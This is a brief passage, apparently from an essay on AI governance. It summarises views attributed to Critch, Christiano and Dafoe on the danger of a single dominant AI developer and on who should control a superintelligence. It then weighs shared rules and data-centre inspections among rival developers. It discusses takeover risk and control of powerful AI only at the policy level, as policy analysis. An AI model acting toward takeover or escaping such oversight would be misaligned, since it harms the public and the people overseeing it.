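Critch regards one powerful developer as a dangerous single point of failure, and he doesn't want people encouraged to take over the world to make it safer. Christiano agrees, but thinks aligned AI could also help rivals negotiate. Even a well-meaning sole developer would face what Dafoe calls constitution design, the problem of deciding who controls a superintelligence and how everyone else shares in what it produces.

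A less risky way to reduce competition is to keep several developers and bind them all to the same rules. The developers would still face some pressure to cut corners, and inspectors would need access to every large data centre. The inspectors' powers could also be abused, particularly if the inspectors answered to one government. Rival governments could share the inspections so that none controlled the information, but each would have to let the others' inspectors into its most valuable laboratories.
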